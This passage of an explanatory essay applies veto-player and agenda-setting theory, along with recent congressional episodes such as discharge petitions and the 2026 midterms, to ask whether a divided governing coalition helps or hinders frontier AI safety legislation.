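# Does a divided governing coalition make frontier AI safety legislation more or less likely?

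## Coalitions, vetoes and what counts as frontier AI safety law

A frontier AI safety law puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models in order to reduce severe or catastrophic risks. Legislators in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have argued over such laws since 2023, both within governing parties and between government and opposition. The dispute is often between a pro-industry faction that wants few binding rules on AI developers and a populist faction that distrusts large technology firms and wants to restrain them for various reasons.

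It is unclear whether a divided governing coalition makes a frontier AI safety law more or less likely, because the same division can block a bill or supply the votes for one. *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis, 1995) quotes a Danish liberal leader on governing with a party of very different principles: "We could stop everything we did not like." A split among US House Republicans had the opposite effect in May 2026, when seven of them joined 211 Democrats to reach the 218 signatures a discharge petition needs to force a vote. The petition brought a bill on union contracts to the floor, bypassing the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson (Axios, *Mike Johnson gets bypassed more than any past speaker*, 2026).

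### What a divided coalition is

A governing coalition is the party, parties or factions whose votes a government normally relies on to pass laws. It may be a formal alliance of several parties, as in much of continental Europe, or one large party with internal factions, as in the United States and the United Kingdom. It is divided on an issue when its members disagree about what the law on that issue should be, even if they agree on other issues.

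A divided governing coalition is different from divided government, the American term for periods when the president's party does not control both houses of Congress. One such period begins in January 2027. Democrats won at least 258 of the 435 House seats in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and they will also hold the Senate, while Donald Trump remains president. Each party could be fully united under divided government, and a party that holds the presidency and both chambers, as Republicans did in 2025 and 2026, can still be split over AI.

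The change in January complicates the idea of a governing coalition. No party will have enough votes to make federal law alone, so the sponsors of any AI law will have to assemble an alliance for that bill, and splits within both parties will matter. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described Democrats as torn between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft.

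A narrow majority differs from a divided coalition, in which members disagree regardless of how many seats they hold. *GOP path to retaining US House majority narrowing as midterms near* (Miranda, 2026) reported that the Republican majority in the House stood at 218 to 212 in August 2026. A margin that thin gives each dissenter more power but does not create dissent. Narrow majorities and divided coalitions often occur together, however. JD Supra's *Discharge Petition* attributes successful petitions to small majorities, weak leadership or a fractured majority party. The House of 2025 and 2026 had both a small majority and a fractured majority party, so when a rebellion succeeded there, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

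Ordinary dissent, in which a member votes against the party on one bill because of a local employer, a personal conviction or a quarrel with the leadership, is common in any legislature. Division differs from it in degree. Division lasts beyond one vote, involves enough members to affect the result, and rests on a position that leaders can anticipate. Leaders rewriting or withholding a bill before anyone has voted is a good sign of division.

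### Vetoes and agendas

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before the law can change. Tsebelis, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished institutional veto players, which a constitution creates (the US president, the Senate), from partisan ones, the parties in a governing coalition. In his theory, how far the law can move depends on the winset, the set of proposals that every veto player prefers to the existing law (the status quo).

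An agenda-setter is a person or body that decides which proposals come to a vote. This power is different from a veto and sometimes greater. In *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002), the agenda-setter makes the others a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so it can choose the version it likes best among those they would accept. This advantage shrinks as the range of acceptable changes shrinks, and it disappears if the veto players can't agree on any change.

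Tsebelis (2000) argues in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that a coalition party has a veto if the government needs its agreement either arithmetically, to win the vote, or politically, to stay in office afterwards. Italy's governments of the 1980s contained five parties, although the Christian Democrats and Socialists had a majority between them. In Tsebelis's account, the other three still had to consent because a partner that lost on a serious issue could resign and bring the government down. A partner that dislikes a policy but will not risk a crisis over it has no veto.

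A faction inside a party is a harder case because its members hold no separate agreement with the government and usually have nowhere else to go. In another of Tsebelis's examples, a parliament has five parties, each with a fifth of the seats. If three of them govern together and refuse outside votes, each of the three has a veto, but if any three parties may combine on any bill, none has a veto because each is replaceable. Similarly, a bloc of rebels has a veto only if the party's leaders cannot find, or will not accept, replacement votes from the opposition. The bloc's power therefore comes partly from its size and partly from the leaders' unwillingness to deal with the other side.

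### The arithmetic of defection

Suppose a party holds 220 of the 435 seats in the House, and all 215 members of the opposition vote against its bill. Each defector takes one vote away from the party and adds one to the other side, so the margin of five shrinks by two at a time. Two defections leave the count at 218 to 217 and the bill passes. A third makes it 217 to 218 and the bill fails. In general, a party with *S* seats facing an opposition with *O* seats survives *d* defections only while

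*S* − *d* > *O* + *d*,

which means that *d* must be less than half the margin. Members who stay away do half the damage. The same party could afford four absences; a fifth would produce a tie, and a tied vote in the House fails.

From January 2027, Democrats will have a large enough House margin that a few defectors will no longer be able to defeat a party-line bill. Stevenson (2026), in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, cites an NBC News estimate of 259 seats to 176, at which it would take 42 defectors. In the Senate, Democrats could lose five of their 56 members on a simple-majority vote and still win. Casey Burgat, a scholar of Congress, told Stevenson that influence would move "from individual holdouts to groups of them". Three House members who disagreed with an AI bill could have blocked it under the narrow majority, but it will take a faction of several dozen under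 the new one.

In the 220-seat example, the three members who can sink their own party's bill can also help pass one the opposition supports, because together with its 215 members they make 218, a majority of the whole House. Blocking a bill is easier, since the three rebels need only vote no when the opposition is already against it. To pass one, they need nearly unanimous support from the opposition, a way to force a vote, and the agreement of the Senate and the president.

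### Who can stop a bill

In the United States, a bill's first obstacle is the committee chair, always a member of the majority party, who chooses which of the committee's many bills get a hearing or a vote. House majority leaders then choose which bills reach the floor. They can use a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, or have the Rules Committee, which often acts for the leadership, set the terms for an ordinary majority vote. Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) shows that this discretion lets a chair or a Speaker stop a bill by doing nothing.

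The discharge petition is generally the only way round them, and the House designed it to be slow. Under the rules in the Congressional Research Service's *Discharge Procedure in the House* (2026), a bill must normally sit in committee for 30 legislative days before a member can file a petition. Members can withdraw their signatures until the count reaches 218. Seven more legislative days must then pass before a signatory can give notice of the motion, and leaders can use that time to bring up the bill on their own terms. Fewer than 4 per cent of petitions between 1935 and 2023 gathered enough signatures, according to the Washington Examiner's *How the 'discharge petition' is frustrating House leadership* (2026), but eight of 23 did between January 2025 and June 2026. Six of the resulting measures passed the House and one became law.

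That record gives some support to each side of the dispute. A few dissenters can overcome a leader's control of the agenda, which may have hidden considerable support for a bill. Seven Republicans signed the petition on union contracts, and 28 voted for the bill, according to the count Representative Rob Bresnahan gave the Washington Examiner. Most of the bills stalled later in the process.

Ending debate on a bill in the US Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 senators, so 41 can keep a bill from a final vote. Tsebelis argues that this threshold gives the United States a permanent kind of divided government, since a president whose party controls both chambers still needs opposition votes in the Senate for almost any significant law. He uses it to explain why the political scientist David Mayhew found no significant difference in the number of important federal laws passed under unified and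 divided government. Leaders can improve a contested provision's chances by attaching it to a must-pass bill, such as the annual defence authorisation.

The president can veto any bill Congress passes, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. By Stevenson's figures, from January 2027 Democrats will need four Republican senators to end debate, but 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Lotz (2026) reports in *The new battle for Congress* that Trump has repeatedly hinted he will use the veto to impede the Democrats' programme. Sarah Binder, who studies legislative gridlock, suggested to Stevenson that because so few senators are near the centre, a bill moderate enough to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, which would be enough to override a veto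 in the Senate.

The European Union has no exact equivalent of a governing party. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 member states vote, must then agree on the same text for it to become law (Council of the EU, *Ordinary legislative procedure*). The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population (Council of the EU, *Qualified majority*). Any 13 states can therefore block a proposal, and as few as four can do so if they contain more than 35 per cent of the population.

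An abstention in the Council has the effect of a vote against. Disagreements within national governments therefore directly influence EU law when coalition parties cannot agree and tell their minister to abstain.

A simple majority in the Parliament is enough at first reading. At second reading, according to the European Parliament, members need an absolute majority, 361 of 720, to amend or reject the Council's position. If a quarter of the members are absent, that is about two-thirds of those present. The nearest thing to a governing coalition is the party groups that usually vote the Commission's proposals through the Parliament, and they can divide by party and by country at the same time.

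Tsebelis counts one veto player in the United Kingdom, the governing party. The cabinet decides which bills get time in the House of Commons, and its majority normally passes them. The House of Lords can amend and delay a bill, but the Parliament Acts allow the Commons to pass most bills without the Lords' consent after about a year. Government rebels can defeat a bill only if they number at least half the government's majority and the opposition votes with them. Members have no routine equivalent of the discharge petition, so they can seldom get a decisive vote on a law that ministers do not want. Ministers can therefore stop frontier AI legislation by not introducing a bill.

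### What counts as a frontier AI safety law

The severe risks in the definition include help with making biological weapons, large attacks on computer systems and the loss of human control over an AI system. Five duties recur in laws and proposals aimed at these risks. A developer must publish a safety framework, a document that states which dangerous capabilities the developer watches for and what it will do if a model has them. It must also test its models for those capabilities and report serious incidents to a public authority, and it may have to admit outside auditors. In the strictest versions, either the developer or a regulator must have the power to halt a model.

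These duties differ considerably in strength. A company that only has to publish a framework can largely choose its own standards. An auditor checks whether the company meets those standards, and a regulator with the power to halt a model can overrule the company. Bills that qualify as frontier AI safety laws can therefore demand very different things, and a divided coalition may compromise on one that requires little.

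Much of what legislators call AI regulation falls outside the definition. Child-safety laws govern how chatbots treat minors, whether or not the underlying model is among the most capable. Copyright laws settle who may use which books and images to train a model. Laws on jobs deal with layoffs and retraining, and laws on data centres deal with land, water and electricity bills. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the midterms, as of September 2026, was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs. It would have given developers of frontier models no new safety duties. A moratorium on data centres is a borderline case. It might well slow the training of new models, but it does not count because it does not oblige a developer to reduce any severe risk.

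### Three outcomes

A legislature working on frontier AI safety can pass a new safety law, weaken an existing one, or leave the law unchanged. Weakening covers repeal, narrower duties, later starting dates and, in the United States, preemption, in which a federal rule displaces state laws on the same subject.

One bill can fall under two of these headings. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft federal framework that would preempt state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group criticized it for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If such a bill adds federal duties but suspends stricter state ones, a count of laws passed will show progress even though developers' obligations have shrunk.

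"No change" also needs careful interpretation. That was the situation in Congress in September 2026, when Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found consensus elusive and Trump still opposed to regulation, although McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development. A supporter of new federal duties would see this as failure. But a faction that blocks a preemption bill also produces no change, and this preserves state safety laws. Tsebelis makes the same point about public budgets, arguing that many veto players preserve high deficits in countries used to them, such as Italy, and low deficits in countries used to those, such as Switzerland.

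The effect of a split also depends on what the coalition would have done without it. If the pro-industry faction would otherwise have prevailed, division may preserve an existing law or make a new one possible. If most of the coalition already favours safety rules, a few dissenters in positions to block legislation can stop a law that would otherwise have passed.

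## The case that division stalls legislation

A government that needs the consent of several factions can change the law less than one that needs the consent of only one, and the more the factions disagree, the less it can change. Tsebelis built his theory of veto players on this claim, which is the main scholarly reason to expect a divided coalition to pass a weak frontier AI safety law or none at all. Even a faction that supports AI safety can block a bill if it prefers the existing law to that bill.

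### The winset on a scale of AI rules

In his 1995 article, Tsebelis shows that adding a veto player can never enlarge the winset, the set of policies that can replace the status quo, because any proposal that satisfies four veto players also satisfies any three of them. Moving one veto player further from another along the same line can't enlarge the winset either, and often shrinks it.

Suppose that AI law can stand anywhere on a scale from 0, no rules, to 10, strict licensing, under which a developer needs a regulator's permission to train or release a model. Existing law stands at 1. The governing coalition contains a pro-industry faction whose ideal law is at 2 and a populist faction whose ideal is at 7, and each accepts a bill only if the bill is closer to its ideal than existing law is. A faction with an ideal point *i* above the status quo *q* therefore accepts a bill *x* when

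*q* < *x* < 2*i* − *q*.

The pro-industry faction's upper limit is 2 × 2 − 1 = 3, so it accepts anything between 1 and 3. The populist faction's limit is 13, which is off the scale, so it accepts anything above 1. Only values between 1 and 3 are therefore acceptable to both.

Where the law falls within that range depends on which faction writes the bill. If the pro-industry faction writes it, it proposes 2, and the populists accept because they prefer 2 to 1. If the populists write it, they propose something just under 3. A coalition united at 7 would have passed a law at 7, so the split removes at least four of the six points of possible change. But a coalition united at 2 would have passed a law at 2, so compared with that, the split doesn't weaken the law and might make it slightly stricter. The argument that division stalls safety laws therefore depends on the assumption that the coalition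 would otherwise have agreed on something fairly strict.

In this model, the most reluctant faction limits how strict a bill can be. If a serious accident moved the populists from 7 to 9, the shared range would still run from 1 to 3, so growing alarm among people who already want strict rules doesn't improve a bill's chances. Adding a third faction at 4 wouldn't change the range either, since it would accept everything the pro-industry faction accepts. But if the accident moved the pro-industry faction from 2 to 4, the range would run from 1 to 7.

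A range of 1 to 3 still leaves room for a modest law, perhaps one that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Tsebelis gives two reasons why even that might fail. A small winset is less likely to contain a proposal that also meets an outside constraint, and if changing the law takes effort, the players won't bother with a change that leaves them only slightly better off. Frontier AI bills take up committee time and provoke heavy lobbying, so party leaders may well decide that a move from 1 to 2 isn't worth the trouble.

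One of Tsebelis's examples is the coalition of Socialists and Communists that governed France from 1981 to 1984. The two parties were too far apart to agree on policy changes, and the Socialists had to drop the Communists before they could enact an austerity programme. The Danish liberal leader who boasted of stopping everything his party disliked also said that, without a compromise, "such a government has to stay away from legislation in such areas."

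### Pivotal voters and party leaders

Tsebelis treats a coalition as a small number of blocs. Keith Krehbiel, an American political scientist, left parties out of his model in his 1998 book *Pivotal Politics*. He ordered the members of a legislature by their policy preferences and identified the pivotal member, who supplies the last vote a bill needs. For a US Senate bill that tightens AI rules and needs 60 votes, that member is the 41st senator from the pro-industry end. If the sponsors need 67 votes to override a veto, it is the 34th.

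If the 34th senator's ideal is at 2 and existing law is at 1, no bill stricter than 3 can survive a veto, because that senator would prefer existing law. Krehbiel calls the range between the pivotal members on either side the gridlock interval, because existing law within it can't be changed in either direction. In his model, a split inside the majority party matters only if it changes the pivotal senator's position. One cautious senator near the pivot can therefore decide how strict the law may be, whereas ten rebels at the far end of the scale have no effect.

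Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins's 2005 book *Setting the Agenda* describes the majority party in the House as a cartel whose leaders control what reaches the floor and use that control to protect the party's record. On this account, leaders should block any bill likely to pass against the wishes of most of their own members. Suppose the majority party's median member is at 2 on a policy scale, the median member of the whole House is at 4, and members may amend any bill freely. If an AI bill reaches the floor, members will amend it to 4. The party's median member is one point from existing law but would be two points from the new law, so the leaders keep the subject off the floor, even though that member would prefer a law at 2 to existing law.

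House leaders can sometimes avoid this difficulty by forbidding amendments, which lets them keep a bill at 2, but they may not want to. The strict version of the theory covers only bills that most of the majority party opposes, but leaders have similar reasons to avoid a bill that splits the party evenly. A floor vote would force each member to side publicly with, for instance, either an important local employer or worried constituents.

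### Evidence from European coalitions

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested his theory on laws about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He identified the laws from an International Labour Organization database and an encyclopedia of labour law. Governments whose parties were further apart produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer produced more, as did those that differed more from their predecessors.

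The test uses only 75 significant laws, an average of five per country over the whole period. In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) used a far larger sample of about 5,600 reforms of welfare, labour, tax and economic policy in 13 countries over 20 years. They identified the reforms from more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports, which they checked against OECD surveys. They placed each governing party on a left-right scale using its election manifestos, then compared years within the same country to see whether there were fewer reforms when the governing parties were further apart.

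Greater distance between the governing parties reduced the number of reforms only in minimal winning cabinets, in which the parties have a majority together and would lose it if any one of them left. There was no such effect for governments in general. In minimal winning cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance between the outermost parties grew from its smallest to its largest value. For minority governments and for coalitions with more parties than they needed, the estimated effect was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Tsebelis's own 1999 data had also shown a statistically significant effect only for minimal winning cabinets.

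That is good evidence that division reduces legislation when every partner is necessary, which is a narrower claim than the one Tsebelis started with. House Republicans had such a small majority in 2025 and 2026 that they were in roughly that position whenever their leaders refused to rely on Democratic votes. In the Senate, the 60-vote threshold makes a majority party more like a minority government.

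The finding has limits as a guide to AI. Angelova and her co-authors counted every separate measure in a package, so their results show how much governments did overall, and a government could adopt many measures while avoiding the one reform that divided it. Taxes and welfare also fit a left-right scale much better than AI does. Events can evidently offset a good part of the effect of a coalition's disagreements, too. In the same data, a recession added about three measures a year, a little over half of the drop associated with a minimal winning cabinet having parties that were very far apart instead of close together.

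Other tests have given mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) found that veto players limited ministers' ability to reform labour markets in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. But Angelova and colleagues report that a study of Irish bills between 1949 and 2000 found only a marginal effect, and that a study of the ratification of 52 international labour conventions found none.

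Each ministry in a coalition belongs to one party, so the other governing parties have reason to fear that its minister will draft bills to suit that party alone. In early research on Germany and the Netherlands, Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg found that parliament spent longer on bills that divided the coalition. They later studied amendments to more than 1,000 bills in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. According to Angelova and colleagues, they found that the final laws reflected a compromise weighted by each governing party's seats, which explained the laws better than the preferences of either the minister or the median party in parliament.

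This is hard to reconcile with the strict veto-player account. If the two factions in the AI example had equal numbers of seats, a weighted compromise would put the law at 4.5. According to the veto-player account, the pro-industry faction should reject that law because it is further from the faction's ideal of 2 than existing law is. Coalition partners may accept such deals because they get something else in return, such as a tax cut or a ministry. Tsebelis explicitly excludes these trades, but they are common in real coalitions. They would allow a divided government to pass a stricter AI law than the range of 1 to 3 suggests, though probably later and in a weaker form than its sponsors wanted.

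### Evidence from Congress

Sarah Binder measured how often Congress fails to act on the issues of the day. Her 1999 paper, *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96*, sought to explain gridlock by how policy preferences are distributed within the parties and between the two chambers, rather than by the usual focus on party control. She counted an issue as salient if unsigned *New York Times* editorials discussed it at least four times during a Congress. Brookings' *Polarized We Govern*, which summarises her later paper covering 1947 to 2012, reports that gridlock rose steadily and by the end affected 75 per cent of salient issues. Talking Points Memo's *Why Congress Gets Nothing Done, In One Chart* noted that gridlock also grew when the views of the typical House member and the typical senator moved apart, whichever party controlled each chamber.

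The second finding fits Tsebelis's theory because the House and the Senate are both veto players. The first is harder to use as evidence against divided coalitions. American parties became more united internally over the same decades in which gridlock rose, so disagreement within them is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase, though a few dissenters may still stop a bill.

*One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee 2022) provides the most direct evidence on splits inside a governing party. Curry and Lee listed 284 policy priorities of congressional majority parties between 1985 and 2020, drawn from party leaders' opening speeches and the low bill numbers that leaders reserve for their main proposals. They used press coverage to judge whether the party got most, some or none of what it wanted, then traced each failure to the point where the bill stopped.

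| Outcome for the majority party | One party held Congress and the presidency (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Got most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Got some of it | 22% | 34% |
| Got none of it | 43% | 51% |
| Share of failures caused by disagreement inside the majority party | about 67% | about 43% |

The difference between the two failure rates was not statistically significant, which fits Mayhew's finding about important laws. Under unified government, the filibuster, the Senate minority's power to prolong debate, accounted for a third of the failures. Disagreement inside the majority party accounted for the other two-thirds, around 20 of the 69 priorities, and in more than half of those cases no bill reached the floor of either chamber. This pattern is what we would expect if party leaders keep divisive subjects away from a vote, as Cox and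 McCubbins argue. Open defeats, such as the Senate's 49 to 51 vote in 2017 against repealing parts of Barack Obama's health law, are unusual. Curry and Lee observe that parties prefer to argue in closed meetings and blame the opposition for stalemate, which makes the filibuster look more important than it is.

The closest of their cases to AI safety is probably the climate legislation of 2009 and 2010, which would have put costly duties on powerful industries to prevent a long-term danger. Democrats held 256 seats in the House but still needed Republican votes to pass their bill there. They had 59 or 60 seats in the Senate, but several Democratic senators from oil- or coal-producing states were expected to vote no, so the bill's supporters needed three to five Republicans. Senate leaders never brought a bill to the floor, even for a vote on ending debate.

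These figures show that internal disagreement is a common cause of failure, but not how often a divided party fails, because Curry and Lee did not record which priorities passed despite serious disagreement. Their coding also requires judgement. When a bill received no formal action, they used its legislative history to attribute its failure to disagreement in the majority party, although a lack of interest or time can leave much the same record. The two assistants who coded the failures initially disagreed on about a quarter of the cases.

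The study also has a selection problem, which probably leads it to understate the effect of division. Leaders choose which priorities to announce, and they may leave out a subject that splits the party badly. Frontier AI safety would have been absent from any list of Republican priorities in 2025, so a count of failed priorities would have missed it.

Earlier research by the same two scholars, however, found that majority parties achieved only ten clear successes out of 254 priorities without support from members or leaders of the minority, according to the University of Maryland. If important laws normally pass with votes from both parties, the governing party's unity matters less than it would in a parliament where the government must rely on its own members.

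### Frontier AI in Congress

Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, made a similar argument about AI, but without the theory. Writing for Axios on 14 September, he judged consensus on federal AI regulation "almost unimaginable" in 2026 and probably through early 2029, whoever won the midterm elections. Trump wanted AI companies to build faster under fewer rules, and the day before the article appeared he had dismissed new safety warnings as the work of "negative forces." Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but had no common plan.

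These politicians were plainly far apart, though nobody has measured their positions on a scale from 0 to 10. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for violators. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, was pressing OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were working on a narrower plan that would require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. Mike Johnson, the House Speaker, rejected an emergency moratorium. He said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit with Trump and the heads of the AI companies as a first step.

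The Thune and Klobuchar plan is the sort of bill the model predicts, modest enough for a reluctant faction to accept, but the president may still block it. If Trump's ideal point is at 1 or below, he will prefer existing law to any stricter bill, and no bill can replace existing law unless Congress can override his veto. Basu likewise wrote that any meaningful regulation would have to survive Trump's veto.

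His forecast therefore supports the general theory better than it supports the claim about divided coalitions. The forecast rests mainly on the distance between the president and the Democrats, which would exist even if both parties were united. Republican divisions probably did not prevent a federal safety law in 2025 and 2026, since a Republican party united behind Trump would not have wanted one.

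Division among Democrats could do more damage after January 2027, when they will control the agenda in both chambers. Even if every Democratic senator votes to override a veto, 11 Republicans will have to join them, and each Democrat who rejects the bill as too strict or too weak will raise that number by one. Disagreement among Democrats could therefore sink a bill that would otherwise have had enough Republican support.

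In the simple model, someone whose ideal law is at 7 will vote for a bill at 2.5 because it improves on 1. That assumption is too optimistic. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence might refuse a law that only requires testing, for fear that it would satisfy the public and delay anything stronger. Angelova and colleagues describe research on similar behaviour by opposition parties under minority governments. These parties sometimes vote against proposals they prefer to existing law, because the government would take the credit or their own voters would resent the compromise. If AI's critics behave the same way, a divided Congress could pass nothing even when majorities in both chambers would welcome a modest law.

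### Stability and direction

In the introduction to his 2002 book, Tsebelis raised an objection to his own theory by asking why anyone should study how far policy can move rather than in which direction. He answered partly that policy stability affects other things, such as how long governments last and how much power judges have. He also argued that the direction depends on who holds office as well as on institutions. He wrote that an observer who knows the veto players' preferences, the status quo and the agenda-setter can predict the outcome quite well, but that usually the agenda-setter is a group or its exact position is unknown.

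The answer is reasonable but limited. How likely a frontier AI safety law is to pass depends partly on whether change is possible at all, which is what the theory is designed to address. The theory sets an upper limit on that likelihood but doesn't predict whether a law will pass. A coalition united at 7 can pass a strict law but may spend its time on housing instead. The theory is much more definite when division makes agreement impossible, because it then rules the law out.

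Tsebelis's argument applies equally to laws that reduce safety duties. If existing law stood at 4, between the two factions, neither could move it closer to its own position. Someone who mainly fears a rollback could therefore accept the whole argument and hope for more division.

Another proposition in the 1995 article, about the cohesion of each veto player, raises a more serious difficulty. Tsebelis shows that if a party decides by majority vote among its members, disagreement inside it can make policy less stable. In his example, three legislators vote by simple majority on the budgets for defence and social security, and each has a different ideal combination. Unless their three ideal points lie on a straight line, two of them can always find a combination that both prefer to the existing one, whatever it is. A single person with a veto restrains change much more, because that person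 accepts only proposals closer to their ideal than existing policy.

The same could happen with AI once a bill covers more than one subject. If members of a party disagree about both safety duties and preemption, two factions that cannot agree on either subject alone could find a package that both prefer to existing law. A split party is therefore an obstacle when the dissenting faction has its own veto, as the smaller partners did in Italy's coalitions. When party leaders can form a majority without that faction, or can win it over with a concession on something else, the disagreement gives them more possible laws to choose from.

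## The case that division opens the way for safety provisions

A faction that loses an argument inside its own party can look for votes outside it. If a governing coalition's leaders are content with existing law and their members stay loyal, no frontier AI safety law will pass, however many opposition members want one. Once the coalition splits, the opposition can seek the votes it lacks from the coalition's dissenters, and it may need only a few if the government's majority is narrow. On this view, supporters of safety rules should prefer a pro-industry government with a rebellious populist wing to a united one.

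### The scale with an opposition and a president

In the simple version of Tsebelis's model, a pro-industry faction at 2 could block any bill stricter than 3 because the government depended on its votes. Suppose that an opposition party at 8 and the populists at 7 together hold a majority, and that existing law is still at 1. Both parties prefer every stricter law on the scale to the existing one. They will probably agree on something between 7 and 8, because for any law outside that range there is one inside it that both like better. The pro-industry faction can no longer stop the bill, because its votes aren't needed to pass it.

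This works only if the coalition's leaders can't keep the bill from a vote and nobody else can block it. An American president whose ideal law is at 2 would veto anything stricter than 3, which shrinks the range back to 1 to 3. Allowing for an override by two-thirds of each chamber, a bill *x* that tightens the rules can become law only if

*x* < 2 × max(*p*, *v*) − *q*,

where *q* is existing law, *p* is the president's ideal and *v* is the ideal of the legislator who supplies the last vote for an override, in whichever chamber is harder to persuade. If that legislator is at 4, the limit rises from 3 to 7. If the legislator is at 2, like the president, the power to override makes no difference.

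Forcing a vote can be worthwhile even when Congress can't override a veto. While leaders block every bill, the law stays at 1. A faction that forces a vote can join the opposition to pass a bill just under 3, and a president whose ideal is 2 will sign it because it is closer to 2 than existing law is. That bill is also stricter than the law at 2 that pro-industry leaders would have written. The gain disappears if the president's ideal is at or below existing law, as Trump's may be.

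### Amendments and petitions

A floor amendment lets a faction defeat its leaders on one provision without voting against the whole bill. A member proposes to add, change or remove text, and a simple majority is usually enough to adopt the change. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This is harder to do in the House, where the Rules Committee normally decides which amendments members may offer.

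Committee members have an earlier chance, when they revise a bill before sending it to the floor. Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, hoped to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). But an amendment depends on a bill that is already advancing, and none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

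The discharge petition exists for bills that leaders refuse to move. Its most striking recent success was a bill to release the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier and convicted sex offender, within 30 days. Thomas Massie, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, and Republican leaders stalled it in line with Trump's wishes (Jacobson, 2025, *The Epstein files, Trump and Congress*). Massie then filed a petition. Every House Democrat eventually signed, but Townhall listed only four Republicans: Massie, Marjorie Taylor Greene, Nancy Mace and Lauren Boebert.

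The petition stayed at 217 signatures while Johnson kept the House out of Washington, which Roll Call (2025) described as a delay of nearly two months. Adelita Grijalva, a newly elected Democrat, took her seat on 12 November and signed immediately. Under the rules, the sponsors would still have had to wait until early December for a vote, according to The Washington Times (2025), but Johnson scheduled one for the following week under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. The bill passed 427 to 1, according to NOTUS. Trump dropped his opposition shortly before the vote and later signed the bill.

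Four Republican signatures had led to a vote in which 427 members supported releasing the files. Most Republicans had evidently been willing to leave the files unreleased unless they were forced to vote, but hardly any wanted to be on record against release. Something similar could happen with AI safety provisions if members believe their voters distrust AI companies.

Because Johnson acted first, the House never had to use the petition to bring up the bill. Counts of successful petitions may therefore understate the procedure's influence. Don Wolfensberger cites figures on the Dreier Roundtable site showing that the House adopted 26 of the 563 discharge petitions filed between 1931 and 2002, and considered another 42 by other means. Leaders presumably gave way in some of those 42 cases because they expected to lose. Even so, only seven bills had become law through the process in 90 years,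 according to Brookings figures in Leader's Edge (2026).

Whether a bill passed by the House becomes law depends heavily on who controls the Senate and the presidency. Axios noted that both of the petitions that succeeded in 2024, on Social Security benefits and on tax relief for disaster victims, led to laws. Democrats held the Senate and the presidency that year, so they were more likely to welcome bills from a cross-party majority in the Republican House. In 2025 and 2026 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and of the eight successful petitions, only the one for the Epstein bill had led to a law by May 2026. These samples are small, but the difference fits the model that includes a president.

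Supporters can also file a discharge petition on a special rule, a resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill. The Congressional Research Service notes that this lets them choose those terms, for instance by limiting hostile amendments. The Rules Committee may respond with its own rule. Leaders can also delay until the last six days of a session, when members cannot offer a discharge motion.

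### Withholding votes

If party leaders need a bill and can't pass it without a faction's votes, the faction can withhold those votes unless the leaders make a change it wants. The leaders must then make the change, find replacement votes in the opposition or let the bill fail. In August 2026, three House Republicans were enough to defeat a party-line bill.

The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservative Republicans, used this tactic on its party's 2017 bill to repeal Obama's health law. Matt Grossmann, who hosts a podcast for the Niskanen Center think tank, observed that the caucus forced changes even though most of its colleagues did not share its views. The concessions never became law because the repeal effort failed in the Senate.

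The annual defence authorisation is the obvious bill to carry AI provisions. In spring 2026, Shakeel Hashim's Transformer newsletter *AI populism's safety problem* relayed a forecast that it was the most likely vehicle for an AI package. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators were already trying to use it. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for safeguards in the 2027 version, although these would bind the Defense Department rather than AI developers.

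Defence bills usually attract votes from both parties, however, so leaders can often replace the votes of a few rebels. Threatening to withhold votes is more effective on a party-line budget bill, but Senate rules largely confine those bills to taxes and spending, and new duties on AI developers would probably not qualify. Withholding votes is therefore a better way to remove an unwelcome AI provision than to add a safety law. Populists who want the rest of the bill also risk losing all of it if their leaders refuse to compromise.

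### New issues and trades

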